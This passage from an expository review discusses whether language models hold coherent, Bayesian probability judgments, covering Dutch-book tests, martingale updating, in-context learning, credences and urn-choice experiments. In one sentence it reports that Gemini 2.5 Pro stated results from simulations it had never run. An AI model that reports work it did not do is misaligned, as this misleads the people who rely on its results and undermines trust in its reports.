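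Zhu and Griffiths (2024) offer a more promising defense in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They found that the models' judgments deviate from the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's. They suggest that in both cases a judgment is an estimate from a few samples of an underlying belief, so the belief can be coherent even if the reported judgments are not. But if sampling noise were the only cause, averaging over wordings should remove the contradictions, and in several of Potash's models it didn't.

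### Coherence within one conversation

Models answer much more coherently when their context includes their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. Across separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book in almost every test. Within one conversation, only 10% of the sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set did for Gemma-4-31B.

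Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. A model's answers within one conversation can also be coherent because of arithmetic. After answering 70% for an event, a model can subtract from 100% to get the probability of the opposite, without using any stored belief about it.

Arithmetic may not fully explain the incoherence. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) tested a Gemma model on dice probabilities, presenting each event with its opposite and requesting explicit reasoning. The incoherence nearly vanished, and the probabilities became more accurate. The experiment changed both the grouping of the questions and the amount of reasoning, so it doesn't show which helped.

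### Updating on evidence

A precise believer also has to change its mind in the right way. Take the coin with unknown bias after ten heads, when the probability of another head is 11/12. A head would raise it to 12/13, and a tail would lower it to 11/13. The expected new probability is

(11/12) × (12/13) + (1/12) × (11/13) = 11/12

which is the same as before. This is the martingale property, and every Bayesian learner has it, because nobody can expect future evidence to move their belief in a particular direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same principle to test whether a model's prior opinion predicts which way it will change its mind.

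Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a list of examples in the prompt and let them continue it. A model's own continuation contains no new information, so its average prediction should not change as the list grows. After 50 coin tosses, most models met this condition when they generated 25 more tosses, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses instead of 25. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition.

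The longer tests may make the models look less Bayesian than they are. Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of error at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers.

They also measured how epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the number of tosses in the prompt, n, increases. For each model, they estimated the coin's bias from many continuations and recorded how much the estimates varied. Under Bayesian inference, this variation should fall roughly as 1/√n. It fell more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when n was small. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

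In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reply that the violations may be temporary in ordinary use. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers from separate runs mostly removed the drift.

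Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They suggest that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty. The procedure may therefore help create the belief it measures, instead of revealing one that already existed.

Explicit reasoning makes a large difference to how accurately models update probabilities. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models the prior probabilities and the reliability of each experiment, and compared the models' updates with exact calculation. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the true family a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent would. With reasoning, the newer open models calculated nearly exact answers on the simple version of the task. On a harder version, which required simulation, Gemini 2.5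 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it came close to the exact answer.

Language models can apply Bayes' rule to the numbers in a prompt, as a person with a calculator can. This doesn't show that their ordinary predictions come from Bayesian updating. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it also doesn't show that training is Bayesian updating over the weights.

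### Do language models have credences?

Keeling and Street ask whether language models have degrees of belief, or credences, at all. They interpret researchers who write about a model's confidence as referring to a real internal state that helps explain its behavior, as a person's confidence does. Probes provide some evidence for such states, because they can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But the activations could carry that information without working as a belief or representing any degree of confidence. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in language models are plausible but unproven.

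Even if language models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. A model's stated confidence is one random draw from several possible statements. How often a model repeats an answer depends on the temperature and sampling method, and some settings make almost any model look consistent. Output probabilities apply to tokens rather than to claims, which are what credences are about. Grouping answers by meaning partly solves this last problem, but Keeling and Street would still ask why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief.

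Economists often avoid such questions by defining credences through choices. On that view, a model holds a precise belief if a single probability distribution can explain how it bets. The Dutch-book tests suggest that often none can, although the models in those tests stated probabilities rather than choosing between bets.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between two urns in a version of Ellsberg's experiment. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show.

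This preference for the known urn looks like imprecise credence, but a precise credence could produce the same choices. A model that gives red a 40% chance in the unknown urn should also choose the known one. Experimenters can distinguish the two by repeating the choice with the prize for a black ball. The precise model should then switch to the unknown urn, while a model that avoids unknown probabilities should not. A model that puts both urns at exactly 50% could also choose the known urn every time without reducing its expected winnings, so the test needs a slightly larger prize for the unknown one. The preference weakened in two models when the experimenters steered them toward sadness, although the urns stayed the same.

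Developers can also build imprecision into a model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains several LoRA adapters on one frozen network and uses their predictions to set a lower and an upper probability for each answer. The model commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. If answer A ranges from 0.55 to 0.70 and answer B from 0.20 to 0.35, the model commits to A. If A ranges from 0.35 to 0.50 and B from 0.30 to 0.40, it returns both answers, even if every adapter gives A the higher probability.

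As with other LoRA ensembles, the ranges don't reflect errors in the frozen network that all the adapters repeat, so the model can give a wrong answer with a narrow range.
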